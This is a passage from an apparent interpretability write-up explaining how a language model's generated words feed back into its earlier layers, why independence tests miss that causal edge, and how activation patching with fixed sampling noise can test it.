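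### Text that a model feeds back to itself

An ordinary language model also becomes recurrent when it generates text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Layer 20 can't affect layer 3 within a single forward pass, but it can change the next word, which changes layer 3 at the next position. The summary graph over layers therefore has an arrow from layer 20 back to layer 3, and all the layers belong to one strongly connected component.

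This route is much narrower than the one in a looped model, which passes its whole state from the last layer back to the first. Sesodia and colleagues contrast such continuous states with reasoning in text, which has to compress each intermediate result into words. A small change in layer 20 has no effect on layer 3 at later positions unless it changes a word. It can still affect layers after layer 20 at those positions directly, through attention. Two features in the same layer can influence each other only through the text, so a group of features from one layer isn't causally mixing unless it also includes the text.

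If the model samples its words from its predicted probabilities, each word has its own noise, unlike the activations. Independence tests still can't find the edge from the activations to the next word, because the text so far determines every activation. Conditioning on that text therefore hides the edge, as in the deterministic chain X → Y → Z.

We can test the feedback directly by patching the late group at one position, choosing the next word with the same random number as in the original run, and letting the model continue. If the word stays the same, the early layers' activations at the next position will too. If the word changes, we can put the original word back and run the next position again. Any change in the early layers that then disappears must have come through the changed word.
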